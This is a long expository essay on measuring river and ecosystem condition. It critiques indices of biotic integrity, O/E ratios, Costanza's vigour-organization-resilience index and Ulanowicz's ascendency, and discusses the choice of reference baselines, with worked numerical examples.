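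In *Evaluating the Ecological Conditions of a Semi-Arid River Basin*, Zare Shahraki, Esmaeili Ofogh and colleagues (2025) tested 60,000 trial indices to find one for the Karun River basin in Iran. They sampled fish and macroinvertebrates at 53 sites in the summer of 2019 and used water and habitat measurements to class 14 sites as least disturbed, 25 as moderately disturbed and 14 as most disturbed. They dropped three sites where they had found no fish and one with a single species. They calculated 54 fish metrics and 363 invertebrate metrics, of which 70 survived the screening. To form the trial indices, they drew between four and nine of these metrics at random, 10,000 times for each number. The index they chose has seven metrics and picked out 92 percent of the disturbed sites.

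If none of the 417 metrics were related to disturbance, about four would be expected to pass a test at the 1 percent level, and the screening included further tests. Even allowing for many overlapping metrics, the 70 that passed are strong evidence that the animals respond to disturbance. But the 92 percent probably overstates how well the index performs, because the researchers chose the index from tens of thousands of candidates using the same sites on which they reported its performance.

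The same caution applies to their finding that fish and invertebrates work better together. The invertebrate index alone identified 90 percent of the disturbed sites and the fish index alone 82 percent. With fewer than 40 disturbed sites, each site accounts for more than two percentage points, so the combined index identified only about one more site than the invertebrate index. A four-metric version did slightly better, at 95 percent. Zare Shahraki and colleagues did not choose it because they expected a broader set of metrics to respond to more kinds of damage, which is a sensible ecological reason but not a statistical one.

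In the Korean index, the scoring method guarantees part of the result. Because the limits come from the reference sites, about three-quarters of those sites score 5 on each of the seven main metrics, and none can score 1, apart from rounding at two of the limits. A reference site could therefore hardly total less than 24, where the good class begins, and it is rated excellent unless more than three metrics score 3 instead of 5. If the metrics varied independently, that rule alone would make about 93 percent of the reference sites excellent. The reported 83 percent is therefore almost no evidence of whether the index works. The figure for impaired sites is more informative because those sites did not set the limits, although they did help to choose the metrics.

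Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Multitaxon Indices of Biotic Integrity for Aquatic Ecosystem Health Assessment*, built three indices for Dongjiang Lake, a deep reservoir in southern China, from surveys of 20 sites in May and September of three years. They describe their checks as tests of internal consistency, not as independent validation. In one check, they replaced some of the metrics with others that had passed the same screening. About 91 percent of the site classes stayed the same, and none moved by more than one class, so the results hardly depend on which of several similar metrics the researchers picked. But all the versions used the same expert-selected reference sites, and if those sites were poorly chosen, every version would be wrong in much the same way.

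### What held-out data can and cannot show

The Great Lakes test checks whether metrics matched SumRank by coincidence. A metric that did so in one half of the wetlands would not be expected to match it in the other half. The correlations fell only slightly, so coincidence played a small part.

Held-out data cannot correct a flaw that both halves of the data share, such as a natural difference between sites that coincides with the difference in human impact. The Korean reference sites from the monitoring programme averaged 286 metres above sea level, and the impaired sites 38 metres. The number of taxa correlated with altitude at 0.54 but with organic pollution at only −0.14. Mountain streams run faster and over coarser beds than lowland rivers, with or without farming nearby, so the index may partly separate uplands from plains. A new sample of Korean streams would have the same pattern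 and confirm the index again.

The Great Lakes could have a similar problem, since their southern wetlands are warmer and more heavily farmed. Two of the four indices deduct points when a large share of species spawn at high temperatures, so a southern wetland might lose points partly for its climate. Zare Shahraki and colleagues tried to guard against this by removing any metric that closely followed altitude, slope or river size among the least disturbed sites. Jun and colleagues could have done the same.

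Another limit is that Cooper and colleagues tested the index against water quality and land cover, the same measures they had used to choose its metrics. The test therefore cannot show whether the index would detect other kinds of damage, such as overfishing. The last step in building the index makes this worse, because it discards metrics that add nothing to the agreement with SumRank, including any that responded only to overfishing.

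Correlating an index with measurements of water and land is an odd way to validate it. Karr wanted to survey fish because measurements of water miss a great deal of damage. If the index agreed perfectly with the other measurements, the survey would be unnecessary. The index is useful where it disagrees with them and is right, but each such case weakens the correlation just as an error would.

An index for China's Haihe basin has several disagreements of this kind. Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an Index Based on Aquatic Insect Biotic Integrity*, collected 10,267 aquatic insects at 32 river sites in 2023 and narrowed 26 candidate metrics down to four. They chose eight reference sites for their clean water, good habitat and uncultivated banks. Two of the eight came out as only fair, with scores of 2.04 and 1.98, and half of the 24 disturbed sites scored higher than either.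 One disturbed site scored 3.09, which counts as healthy. (The paper labels a reference site with 3.11 as merely sub-healthy, although its own cut-off for healthy is 2.96.)

The two low-scoring reference sites may have suffered damage that the selection criteria missed and the insects revealed, or the index may be wrong about them. The scores cannot show which explanation is right, and the researchers don't discuss the two sites. They do concede that their reference sites are only the least disturbed in a basin with almost no undisturbed rivers left.

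Better evidence comes from damage with a known cause and date, such as the sediment at Wertz Woods and the chlorine at Copper Slough. Karr's index responded to both. Two streams are a small sample, but nobody had chosen its metrics to fit either event.

### Suter's case against adding things up

The American environmental scientist Glenn Suter argued in *A Critique of Ecosystem Health Concepts and Indexes* (1993) that an index would be a poor tool even if it tracked disturbance, including on new data. Besides arguing that ecosystems are not organisms, he objected to combining unlike variables in one number. In his view, such a number has no clear meaning, cannot help with prediction or diagnosis, lets good results hide a bad one, and does not show why it is high or low. He wanted assessors to use the ecosystem's actual responses instead.

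These indices do combine unlike variables. Karr's index, for example, adds a count of darter species to a percentage of diseased fish. Modern indices first put every metric on a common scale, which removes the mismatched units but also sets how much a change in one metric counts relative to a change in another. In the Karun index, the scale for mayflies and stoneflies runs from 2 taxa to 10, so one extra taxon counts for an eighth of the scale. A fall of 1.4 percentage points in the share of Caenidae, a family of silt-tolerant mayflies, counts the same, as does a rise of 7.3 percentage points in the share of fish that spawn on gravel. These equivalences result from the ranges the researchers chose for scaling each metric, not from a judgment that the changes matter equally.

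The best reply is that unlike metrics can detect damage together when each is nearly useless alone. Karr had asserted this in 1981, and the bulrush index from the Great Lakes supports it with numbers. None of its eleven metrics correlated with SumRank more strongly than 0.30, and the weakest managed only 0.04. The index made from them correlated at more than 0.6, even in the wetlands set aside for testing. This is about what one should expect. If k metrics are equally variable and uncorrelated with each other, and each correlates with disturbance at rᵢ in the expected direction, their sum correlates at

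r = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / √k

For the bulrush metrics this gives 2.07 / √11, or about 0.62. Disturbance pushes all the metrics the same way, while chance effects on individual metrics tend to cancel out. Removing duplicate metrics matters because chance effects that two metrics share don't cancel.

This is a good argument for adding up metrics to find out whether a site is disturbed. It gives no reason to think the total measures a property called integrity, and it doesn't address Suter's other complaints.

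A single index score is poorly suited to prediction. A toxicologist can expose minnows to a pesticide and estimate how many will die at a given dose. To predict how the same dose would change a fish index, the toxicologist would have to estimate its effect on every metric and then add up the points. The separate estimates would be more useful than the total. Karr probably would not have considered this a serious flaw, since he designed his index to assess the present state of a community.

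### Can the score point to a cause?

The lack of diagnosis is more serious, because the law has often required proof of a cause, and a polluter can't be identified from a total of 32 out of 60. Karr wrote in 1991 that courts had historically limited a discharge only on proof that it was degrading the water, and that before 1972 the government had rarely managed to link damage to a particular source.

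Defenders answer that the separate metrics can still be read. Karr suggested in 1981 that certain metrics, or sets of them, might show whether poor water, poor habitat or overfishing was to blame, though he had no guidelines yet. Some metrics have a plausible link to a cause. Fish that spawn on gravel need it clean, so a fall in their numbers suggests silt or a dredged channel. In the Karun, the share of plant-eating fish species was lower where the water was muddier, probably because fine sediment stops algae from growing on the stones where these fish graze.

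Modern methods of choosing metrics, however, can make it harder to diagnose the cause of damage. To avoid chance correlations, Cooper and colleagues favoured metrics that correlated with water quality, land cover and the combined measures of disturbance. But a metric that responds to every kind of disturbance is nearly useless for finding a cause. Their rule would tend to eliminate a metric that responded only to phosphorus, even though it would be excellent for diagnosis.

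Calculating a separate index for each group of organisms can show differences that a single score would hide. At Dongjiang Lake, Wang and colleagues did this for macroinvertebrates, zooplankton (tiny drifting animals) and phytoplankton (drifting algae). In May 2023 the phytoplankton index fell sharply at disturbed sites upstream, in the lake and downstream, and by September it had partly recovered. The macroinvertebrate index also declined in 2023, but mainly upstream and downstream, and it stayed fairly steady in the lake. The researchers suspect dredging, which directly disturbs animals on the bottom, and heavy rain, which washes in nutrients that algae respond to within weeks. They did not test this explanation, but they could propose it because they had separate indices to compare. An average of the three would have shown a decline in 2023 but not how the groups differed.

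### Two streams that score 44

Suter uses the term "eclipsing" for the way good results mask a bad one. Karr's data contain an example. Wertz Woods, the wooded headwater in Indiana, and Station 220, a larger site on the Fox River in Illinois, both scored 44, which rates as "fair". The table gives each count or percentage, then the points.

| Metric | Wertz Woods | Station 220 | Difference in points |
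|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 9 → 5 | 14 → 3 | Wertz Woods +2 |
| Intolerant species | 0 → 1 | 2 → 5 | Station 220 +4 |
| Darter species | 1 → 3 | 1 → 3 | none |
| Sucker species | 1 → 3 | 2 → 5 | Station 220 +2 |
| Sunfish species | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | none |
| Green sunfish | 0% → 5 | 9% → 3 | Wertz Woods +2 |
| Hybrids | 0% → 5 | no figure → 5 | none |
| Individuals | 122 → 5 | 106 → 5 | none |
| Omnivores | 16% → 5 | 25% → 3 | Wertz Woods +2 |
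| Insectivorous cyprinids | 66% → 5 | 19% → 3 | Wertz Woods +2 |
| Top carnivores | 0% → 1 | 1% → 3 | Station 220 +2 |
| Diseased or damaged fish | 0% → 5 | 0% → 5 | none |
| **Total** | **44** | **44** | **none** |

The sites differ on seven of the twelve metrics. Wertz Woods is 8 points ahead on four of them and 8 points behind on the other three, so the differences cancel exactly. (It scores higher for 9 species than Station 220 does for 14 because a headwater should hold fewer.)

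Wertz Woods and Station 220 both score 44, but that total hides differences that could matter to a manager. Wertz Woods has lost its sensitive species and has no top carnivores, though insect-eating minnows still dominate the catch. Station 220 still has two sensitive species, but the balance has started to shift towards omnivores and green sunfish. A manager might reasonably hurry to protect the sensitive species at Station 220, while at Wertz Woods it would make more sense to ask whether such species could return from elsewhere.

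Eclipsing can also hide a change at one site. If both sensitive species disappeared from Station 220, its score would fall by 4 points. But if omnivores also fell from 25 to 15 percent of the catch over the same period, and green sunfish from 9 to 3 percent, the site would gain 2 points for each. The total would stay at 44 and the class at fair.

A total of 44 is not unusual in this respect. Twelve metrics, each scored 1, 3 or 5 points, can add up to 44 in 28,314 ways. Many of these combinations could never occur in a real stream, but plenty could.

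Combining more groups of organisms adds more opportunities for masking. Zare Shahraki and colleagues found that many sites, especially those in the middle of the range, scored higher on their combined index than on the one based on invertebrates alone. They accept that this could be called masking. They advise using the combined score to sort sites into classes and the separate indices to find out what is wrong.

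That is essentially Karr's defence too. Anyone who reads the metrics beside the total will see that Wertz Woods and Station 220 are different. For readers who have the full table, this completely answers Suter's claim that the reasons for a score are unknown, because they can trace every point to a count of fish.

But people often don't have the full table. The Great Lakes researchers add up ten or eleven metrics for each patch of vegetation, average the patches in a wetland, and place it in one of five classes. Someone who sees only the final map cannot tell a wetland that is middling throughout from one with healthy fish among its lilies but hardly any sensitive fish among its cattails. The defence therefore depends on what an agency publishes and what its rules use. If the rules use only the total, each metric affects the decision only through its share of the points.

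### Counting the missing species

Assessors can avoid most of the adding by dividing the number of expected species found at a site by the number expected there. This ratio of observed to expected species is called O/E. It builds on *A Preliminary Classification of Running-Water Sites in Great Britain* (Wright, Moss and colleagues, 1984), which used environmental data to predict which type of invertebrate community a site should have.

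The usual method starts from reference sites only. Researchers sort these into groups with similar animals, then find out which natural features, such as altitude, slope and geology, distinguish one group from another. For a new site, the same features give the probability that it belongs to each group. Suppose a site has a 70 percent chance of belonging to group A and a 30 percent chance of belonging to group B, and that a certain mayfly turns up in samples from 90 percent of the sites in A and 40 percent of those in B. The chance of finding it at the new site, if the site is undamaged, is

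0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

The expected number of species, E, is the sum of these chances. Many users include only species with a chance of at least one-half, because the absence of a rare species means little. Suppose eight species qualify:

E = 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.70 + 0.55 + 0.50 = 6.0

If a biologist finds three of the eight species, O/E is 3 / 6.0 = 0.5, so half the expected species are missing. An undamaged site should score about 1, though it can score a little higher by chance. Finding all eight would give 1.33.

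This ratio meets several of the objections. Its meaning is obvious, unlike that of a score of 44 out of 60. It doesn't require weighing species counts against percentages. An introduced species cannot raise it, because it counts only expected species. Each site also has its own set of expected species, so a lowland river need not match a mountain stream, provided there are enough lowland reference sites to base the prediction on.

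O/E also avoids much of the circularity, because nobody chooses the species for their response to disturbance and damaged sites play no part in building the model. A lower ratio at polluted sites is therefore evidence that the index detects damage.

Eclipsing can still occur with O/E. Two sites at 0.5 may have lost different species, and the loss of a sensitive stonefly counts the same as the loss of a hardy worm. As with Karr's metrics, the remedy is to look at what lies behind the score, in this case the list of missing species. The ratio also leaves out some things that Karr's index includes. A species counts as present even if it has fallen from a thousand individuals to one, or if its members are diseased. At Station 6 on Black Creek, omnivores made up more than half of the fish, and O/E would be the same if they made up nine-tenths, as long as the same species were present.

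## How is ecosystem health measured?

An ecosystem can be healthy without its original species, so researchers who measure health look at how well it works and how it responds to harm. David Rapport, an ecologist at the University of Guelph in Canada, looked for signs that an ecosystem is failing, as a doctor looks for symptoms. The American ecological economist Robert Costanza instead proposed measuring three properties of a working ecosystem and multiplying them.

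Rapport and colleagues were already writing about "ecosystem medicine" in 1979. In a 1999 commentary in *Ecosystem Health*, Rapport, Böhm and nine other advocates, including Costanza and Karr, describe how this became a field with its own international society. Its founders came from medicine, veterinary medicine, ecology and economics, and its first symposium, in Ottawa in 1994, drew more than 800 people from 33 countries.

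### Signs of distress

In 1985 Rapport, Henry Regier and T. C. Hutchinson described an "ecosystem distress syndrome", a set of changes that tend to appear when people put an ecosystem under stress. According to the review *Ecosystem health towards sustainability* (2017), they took the idea from the physiologist Hans Selye, who had identified common symptoms of stress in mammals. Rapport (1995), in *Ecosystem Health*, lists these signs for ecosystems on land:

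- fewer species, and less genetic variety within them;
- nutrients leaching out of the soil;
- less plant growth;
- a shift towards introduced species;
- wider swings in the numbers of individual species;
- more disease;
- smaller dominant organisms.

In lakes and rivers the signs are the same, except that nutrient levels and plant growth rise instead of falling, because nutrients lost from the land collect in the water.

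Lakes Ontario and Erie, the lower Great Lakes, show several of these signs. Before European settlement took hold in the early nineteenth century, their basin had abundant and varied forests, fish and mammals. Settlers then farmed and logged it intensively, fished the lakes commercially and built canals. Soils lost fertility and fish became scarcer. After decades of overfishing and the spread of introduced species, many native fish species died out. Introduced open-water species replaced specialized fish that fed near the shore and the bottom. Lake Erie also became eutrophic, meaning so rich in nutrients that algae grow thickly, and the bottom water across large areas of its central basin periodically ran out of oxygen. People lost a thriving commercial fishery and almost all the commercial timber, and were under health advisories to limit how much of the contaminated fish they ate.

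Serious damage to a eutrophic lake is obvious without an index, but it is harder to say which property of the ecosystem each observation measures. Advocates of the health approach count the scarcity of fish as a loss of productivity. But the lake produces more algae than before, so whether productivity fell or rose depends on which organisms are counted.

Rapport concedes that the absence of signs does not prove health, because some failing systems show none early on. His list also does not specify how many signs are needed for a diagnosis. Individual signs can still help identify a cause. In the 1960s, the ecologist W. T. Edmondson suspected that city sewage was making Seattle's Lake Washington eutrophic, and the water improved dramatically after the city diverted the sewage.

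### Vigour, organization and resilience

Costanza wanted a definition of health that went beyond the absence of disease. In 1992, after surveying how different fields use the word, he proposed that a healthy system is active, keeps its organization and autonomy over time, and is resilient to stress. He meant this to apply to any complex living system, from a cell to an economy. *Ecosystem health and ecological engineering* (Costanza, 2012) restates the three components as vigour, organization and resilience.

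Vigour is a system's activity, metabolism or productivity. For an ecosystem, the usual measure is gross primary production, the total energy or organic matter that plants and algae produce by photosynthesis in a given time. In *What is a healthy ecosystem?*, Costanza and Mageau (1999) call vigour the easiest component to measure and compare it to the gross domestic product of an economy, but add that vigour alone is not an adequate measure of health.

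Organization is the number and diversity of interactions among a system's parts. It depends on both the number of species and how they are connected. If each animal eats only one or two kinds of prey, Costanza and Mageau consider the system more organized than one with the same number of species in which everything eats everything. Counting species would not reveal this difference, so they recommend estimating organization from a map of who eats whom and how much.

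Resilience is the ability to keep structure and behaviour under stress, and ecologists measure it in two ways. Stuart Pimm measured how long a system takes to recover, whereas C. S. Holling measured how much stress it can take before it flips into a different state. Costanza combines them:

resilience = maximum stress / return time

A grassland that recovers from a severe drought within a year therefore scores higher than one that takes five years to recover from the same drought. The ratio also gives some very different systems the same score. If one lake can absorb eight units of pollution and recovers in four years, and another can absorb two units and recovers in one year, both score 2, even though only the first would survive a spill of three units.

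Measuring the maximum stress an ecosystem can withstand directly would mean stressing it until it collapsed. Costanza and Mageau propose doing this in a computer simulation, so the result depends on the model's accuracy. Return time is easier to observe because droughts, fires and floods disturb ecosystems without any intervention by researchers. Rapport reports that in semi-arid grasslands, areas already under stress recovered from drought more slowly than unstressed ones. Researchers can also study recovery on a small scale by exposing soil to heat or heavy metals in a laboratory and tracking how well it decomposes organic matter. This ability first drops and then recovers, though sometimes not to its original level.

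Costanza and Mageau also suggest a shortcut, which is to take the ratio of gross primary production to respiration, where respiration is the energy organisms use to stay alive. A system that produces more than it uses should have a reserve for recovery. They present this as a hypothesis they had yet to test.

### Multiplying the three

Costanza's proposed index is

health = V × O × R

where V is vigour in its measured units, and O and R are indices of organization and resilience that run from 0 to 1. He describes the result as vigour weighted by the other two.

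An advantage of multiplying vigour, organization and resilience instead of adding them is that the product is zero if any component is zero, so the other two cannot make up for its absence. Costanza calls a system without vigour "crystallized", like ice or rock; one without organization "eutrophic", like an over-fertilized pond; and one without resilience "brittle". Farms and plantations come close to being brittle, as do some forests that depend on regular fires. People have kept putting out fires in the ponderosa pine forests of the western United States, so the trees now grow in dense thickets, nutrients cycle more slowly, pests and diseases break out more often, and wildfires are more destructive.

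A high score on one component can still offset partial losses in others. In the following invented example, a marsh grows four times as much plant matter as a woodland but is less organized and less resilient. Vigour is measured in grams of plant growth per square metre per year.

| | Marsh | Woodland |
|---|---|---|
| Vigour | 2,000 | 500 |
| Organization | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Resilience | 0.5 | 0.75 |
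| **Health, with vigour in grams** | **300** | **300** |
| Health, with vigour in kilograms | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Health, with the logarithm of vigour in grams | 0.50 | 1.62 |
| Health, with the logarithm of vigour in kilograms | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| Health, counting only growth above 400 grams | 240 | 60 |

The marsh and the woodland get the same score, just as two very different streams both scored 44 on Karr's index. Changing the units alone can never reorder the sites, because it multiplies every score by the same number. For example, switching from grams to kilograms divides both scores by 1,000 and leaves them equal.

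Other changes of scale can change which ecosystem scores as healthier. Scientists often take logarithms of quantities that vary as widely as plant growth. With the logarithm of vigour in grams, the woodland scores more than three times as high as the marsh. With the logarithm of vigour in kilograms, the marsh scores higher and the woodland's health is negative, which has no meaning. The ranking changes because switching units subtracts the same amount from both logarithms, which does not affect both products equally. Setting a minimum below which growth does not count also makes the marsh score higher.

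### Does normalizing help?

Normalizing every component, usually to a scale from 0 to 1, prevents negative scores. However, there are several ways to normalize, and they give conflicting results for the marsh and the woodland.

Dividing each site's vigour by the highest value in the survey only changes the units again, so the marsh and the woodland stay level at 0.15. Another common method rescales vigour so that the lowest site in the survey gets 0 and the highest gets 1. If the least productive site grows 400 grams and the most productive is the marsh, the marsh scores 0.15 for health and the woodland about 0.04. If the survey then adds a patch of desert where nothing grows, the two are level again. Their ranking therefore depends on which other sites are surveyed, even when neither the marsh nor the woodland has changed.

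A more sensible method is to divide vigour by the amount expected for that type of ecosystem. Suppose an undamaged marsh grows 2,500 grams and an undamaged woodland 500. The marsh then has a vigour of 0.8 and a health of 0.12, and the woodland has 1 and 0.6. This requires knowing the expected value, and Rapport admits that there are seldom enough similar ecosystems to establish a normal range, though some regions have enough inland lakes. The method also still assumes that more growth is better, so a lake with twice the normal amount of algae would have a vigour of 2. To correct this, the vigour score would have to fall again above some optimum, which someone would have to choose.

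Organization and resilience already run from 0 to 1, but they have a similar problem. Multiplying them only makes sense if 0.8 is twice as much organization as 0.4. In the product, halving organization lowers the index as much as halving vigour does, and doubling vigour cancels the loss. Costanza and Mageau call for weights that reflect how much a system's survival depends on each part and that change as the system changes. The simple product has no such weights, so it is open to Suter's objection to combining unlike variables.

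### Ascendency, a measure of organized flow

Robert Ulanowicz, a theoretical ecologist at the University of Maryland, developed a way to estimate all the components from one set of data. The data are the flows of energy or material between parts of an ecosystem, such as the amount of carbon that passes from algae to snails in a year. His measure, ascendency, is the total flow multiplied by the degree to which it follows definite routes.

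Write Tᵢⱼ for the flow from part i to part j, and T for the sum of all flows. Lᵢ is the total leaving part i, and Eⱼ the total entering part j. If consumers took food from every source in proportion to how much that source supplied, the flow from i to j would be Lᵢ × Eⱼ / T. Ulanowicz compares each actual flow with this figure and averages the logarithms of the ratios, giving larger flows more weight. The result is the average mutual information, or AMI:

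AMI = Σ (Tᵢⱼ / T) × log₂ [Tᵢⱼ × T / (Lᵢ × Eⱼ)]

Ascendency is then

A = T × AMI

The AMI is high if knowing where a unit of food came from reveals a lot about where it is going. In an invented pond, for example, snails and shrimps share two foods, algae and dead leaves, and together eat 100 units of food a year.

| | Specialists | Mixed diets | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algae to snails | 50 | 40 | 25 |
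| Algae to shrimps | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Dead leaves to snails | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Dead leaves to shrimps | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| AMI | 1 | 0.28 | 0 |
| **Ascendency** | **100** | **28** | **0** |
| Overhead | 0 | 144 | 200 |

In the mixed diets, algae supply 50 units and snails eat 50, so without preferences the flow from algae to snails would be 50 × 50 / 100 = 25. The actual flow is 40, or 1.6 times as much. The base-2 logarithm of 1.6 is 0.68, and since this flow is 0.4 of the total, it adds 0.27 to the AMI. The flow from dead leaves to shrimps adds the same amount. Each of the two flows of 10 is 0.4 times what it would be without preferences and subtracts 0.13, so the AMI is about 0.28.

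All three ponds have the same species and the same total flow, so a species count and a measure of productivity would give the same results for each. But if disease killed the snails, nothing would eat the algae in the pond of specialists, while in the pond of generalists the shrimps, which already eat algae, would continue to do so.

Overhead measures these alternative routes. To calculate it, Ulanowicz first applies Shannon's formula to flows instead of species:

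U = −Σ (Tᵢⱼ / T) × log₂ (Tᵢⱼ / T)

U is the AMI's upper limit, which a network reaches when every unit of food has only one possible route. Overhead is the gap between them, multiplied by the total flow:

overhead = T × (U − AMI)

Costanza and Mageau suggest using T for vigour, AMI for organization and U − AMI for resilience. Multiplying these gives 0 for both the specialists and the generalists, and about 40 for the mixed diets. This fits Costanza's view that health is a balance, but the arithmetic guarantees it, because organization and resilience divide U between them and the product is largest when each has half. Whether real ecosystems last longest near that point is an empirical question. *Quantifying sustainability* (Ulanowicz, Goerner and colleagues, 2009) develops a related measure that draws on thermodynamics as well as networks and information theory. In a follow-up on economies,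 Goerner, Lietaer and Ulanowicz (2009) describe efficiency and resilience as equally essential to a system that lasts.

High ascendency by itself is not a sign of health. Suppose the mixed-diet pond were fertilized until four times as much food flowed along the same routes. Its ascendency would rise from 28 to 111, higher than that of the specialists' pond. Costanza and Mageau therefore plot ascendency against overhead and look for a healthy region between the extremes.

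They tried this on published data for six estuaries. The Swartkops and the Kromme, both in South Africa, had the largest total flows. Farms and industry heavily pollute the Swartkops, while the Kromme is fairly pristine and came out in what they considered the healthier position. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they explained the positions after seeing them and had no independent measure of health to check them against. The data are also hard to collect, because someone has to estimate how much of everything each group eats.

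Costanza and Mageau expect the healthy region of the plot to lie nearer the overhead end for estuaries, where conditions change constantly, and nearer the ascendency end for the open ocean. They also plotted a simulated plankton community off southern Africa after an upwelling, when deep water brings nitrogen to the surface and flushes most of the plankton away. At first the total flow fell and overhead rose. As nitrogen ran short, ascendency rose and overhead fell, and by day 18 the community had high ascendency, low overhead and little total flow. These changes were normal, although they moved the community across much of the plot in under three weeks, so a single position is of little use unless one knows the path that such a system normally takes.

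### A reef, a lake and a bog

Each component of health can be misleading on its own. For example, seaweed that overgrows a coral reef can make it hard for young corals to settle, and the reef may stay overgrown for years despite storms and restoration efforts. Such a reef is highly resilient in Holling's sense, but few divers or fishers would call it healthy.

In Costanza's framework, resilience is only one component of health, and a healthy system balances it with vigour and organization. A reef that loses its corals usually loses many of the animals that live among them, so its organization falls. But the health score is the product of the three components, so with vigour unchanged it falls only if the loss of organization outweighs the gain in resilience. If organization drops from 0.8 to 0.4 while resilience rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the score does not change.

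Rapport's approach also doesn't rule out the seaweed reef merely because it differs from a coral reef. He accepts that many ecosystems have several self-perpetuating states and that more than one may be healthy. Large bottom-dwelling fish have dominated the lower Great Lakes in some periods, and small open-water fish in others. By 1995 the lakes held a mixture of introduced salmon, alewife and smelt that appeared able to perpetuate itself. Rapport asked whether this community was healthy and left the question open.

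The over-fertilized lake has high vigour. Costanza replies that nutrient pollution usually lowers organization and resilience by more than it raises metabolism, because the lake ends up with fewer species and shorter food chains. He adds that naturally eutrophic lakes have developed greater diversity along with their high metabolism and are healthier. This plausibly describes how lakes usually behave, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. If algal growth triples, the score drops only if organization times resilience falls below a third of its former value. Enough extra algae could outweigh almost any loss, because vigour has no upper limit in Costanza's index, while organization and resilience cannot exceed 1.

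Costanza and Mageau have a second argument for calling the over-fertilized lake unhealthy. They count a system as healthy if it reaches its full expected lifespan, and pollution ends the clear lake's life too soon, even if the lake would eventually have become eutrophic anyway. By this standard, the polluted lake is unhealthy whatever its score. But the argument compares the lake with its earlier state, which would have lasted longer without pollution, and Costanza elsewhere rejects a return to a prior state as an arbitrary goal.

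A bog causes the opposite problem. Its water is acidic and poor in nutrients, so plants grow slowly and few species can live there, even if nobody has ever disturbed it. Its vigour is low and its organization may be too, so Costanza's index would put it near the crystallized plane, where rocks and ice also fall. If a farmer drained and fertilized it, plants would grow faster and more species might move in, and the score could well go up even as the bog was destroyed. Karr's method avoids this because it compares a bog with other bogs.

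Costanza and Mageau could reply that their assessment is meant for comparing similar ecosystems and that the healthy region differs between systems. A bog could then count as healthy. But the index would need a standard for each type of ecosystem, as Karr's does, and researchers could no longer use it to rank a bog against a lake. Sven Jørgensen and colleagues want to avoid such standards. Their criteria, which *Ecosystem health towards sustainability* adopts, call for indicators that work over large areas and don't depend on a reference state. As the bog shows, it is hard to meet those criteria with measures of growth and diversity.

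### Where human purposes come in

Advocates of ecosystem health don't claim that the three components settle every case. Rapport and colleagues define health as the capacity for renewal and for meeting reasonable human goals. By this definition, the seaweed reef is unhealthy partly because it no longer supplies the fish that people depended on, and the over-fertilized lake is unhealthy partly because nobody can drink from it or swim in it. Rapport also holds that an abnormal ecosystem can still be healthy, depending on whether the change has impaired its services.

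Rapport argues that an ecosystem can be healthy only if a society's use of it is compatible with its ability to maintain and repair itself, so the society cannot make it healthy by declaring it so. A forest could be healthy whether people manage it for timber, for wildlife or as a home for its indigenous inhabitants. But if they keep up the timber harvest at the expense of wildlife and clean water, Rapport would not call the forest healthy, even if the harvest were sustainable.

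This makes the definition more reasonable but harder to measure. The bog may store carbon and hold back floodwater, which would count in its favour, but neither service appears in V × O × R. An assessor would have to add them and decide how much they matter compared with growth and diversity. Costanza accepts that health implies goals and sees an advantage in stating them openly. But readers can't see those goals in the product unless the assessor also reports the components and explains the scales.

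Karr wanted a simpler approach, and the 1999 commentary he co-signed cites him for the view that direct biological measures are more convincing and are enough to show how far people have degraded a living system. *Ecosystem health towards sustainability* describes indicators of vigour, organization and resilience as generally applied in health assessments, but some recent work has followed Karr's approach. In 2026, Wang and colleagues at Dongjiang Lake and Kong and colleagues in the Haihe basin used indices of biotic integrity but presented their results as assessments of health.

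## Which baseline should a site be compared with?

Karr's index and the O/E ratio both depend on an estimate of how many species a site should have, which depends on the baseline. Suppose a biologist catches nine native species in a small river. The richest comparable rivers nearby now hold 10 species, collectors' records from around 1820 suggest 18, and a reconstruction of the river without any human influence suggests 30. Under the three-band method, which divides the expected maximum into thirds, the same catch scores 5 points against the first baseline, 3 against the second and 1 against the third.

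| Baseline | Expected maximum | One-third | Two-thirds | Score for nine species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rivers today | 10 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Records from 1820 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| No human influence | 30 | 10 | 20 | 1 |

Five of Karr's twelve metrics count species. If different baselines gave each of these five a score of 5, 3 or 1 while the other seven stayed at a combined 27 points, the same catch would total 52 (good), 42 (fair) or 32 (poor). Small errors in estimating the expected maximum often don't change a score. Nine species earn 3 points for any maximum from 14 to 27, but they would earn 5 at 13 and 1 at 28.

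Biologists have used the term "reference condition" for several different baselines, which Stoddard and colleagues (2006) tried to separate in *Setting Expectations for the Ecological Condition of Streams*. Minimally disturbed condition is the state of streams that people have not significantly altered. Historical condition is the state of streams at a chosen time in the past, such as before industrialization. Least disturbed condition is the best found in today's landscape, and best attainable condition is what those least disturbed sites would reach with the best feasible land management. Stoddard and colleagues wanted to reserve the phrase "reference condition for biological integrity" for a natural state, so that people would not mistake the best stream in a county of maize fields for an undisturbed one.

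### A river without people

"The state before human influence" can mean the state a site was in before people arrived, or the state it would be in today if they never had. Ecologists can partly reconstruct the earlier state from fossils, pollen and sediment layers, but it may be a poor guide to the present. For example, when people first reached North America, the part of Indiana where Black Creek now flows was probably under an ice sheet or close to one.

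The second meaning, the river as it would be now without people, comes closer to what Karr wanted, but nobody can observe it. The philosopher J. Michael Scoville (2016), in *A Defense of Integrity as a Conservation Concept*, calls this the indeterminacy problem. An ecologist has to start from some past state of a site and work out how it would have changed if people had never modified it, but many accidents would have affected the result. A flood that let one fish into a watershed, or a fire that missed a valley, might have led to a different community. The further back the starting point, the more such accidents there are.

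Minimally disturbed sites are the usual substitute for undisturbed ones. Using them doesn't require reconstructing past conditions, only evidence that people have left the sites nearly alone, such as maps of roads, farms and dams. But many regions have no such sites. Even remote lakes receive pollution from the air, and the places that people have left alone are often steep, cold or infertile, so they may be a poor baseline for a lowland river.

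### Old records

A preindustrial baseline requires evidence from the time, such as museum specimens, land surveys, catch records or travellers' descriptions. Fausch and colleagues used historical fish records to draw their lines of maximum species richness. Such records are better evidence of a species' presence than of its absence, since a collector may have missed it or not kept it. Early collectors also seldom noted how many fish they caught or how long they fished. A list of species can therefore set expectations for the five of Karr's metrics that count species, but not for the seven that depend on the number, proportions or health of individual fish.

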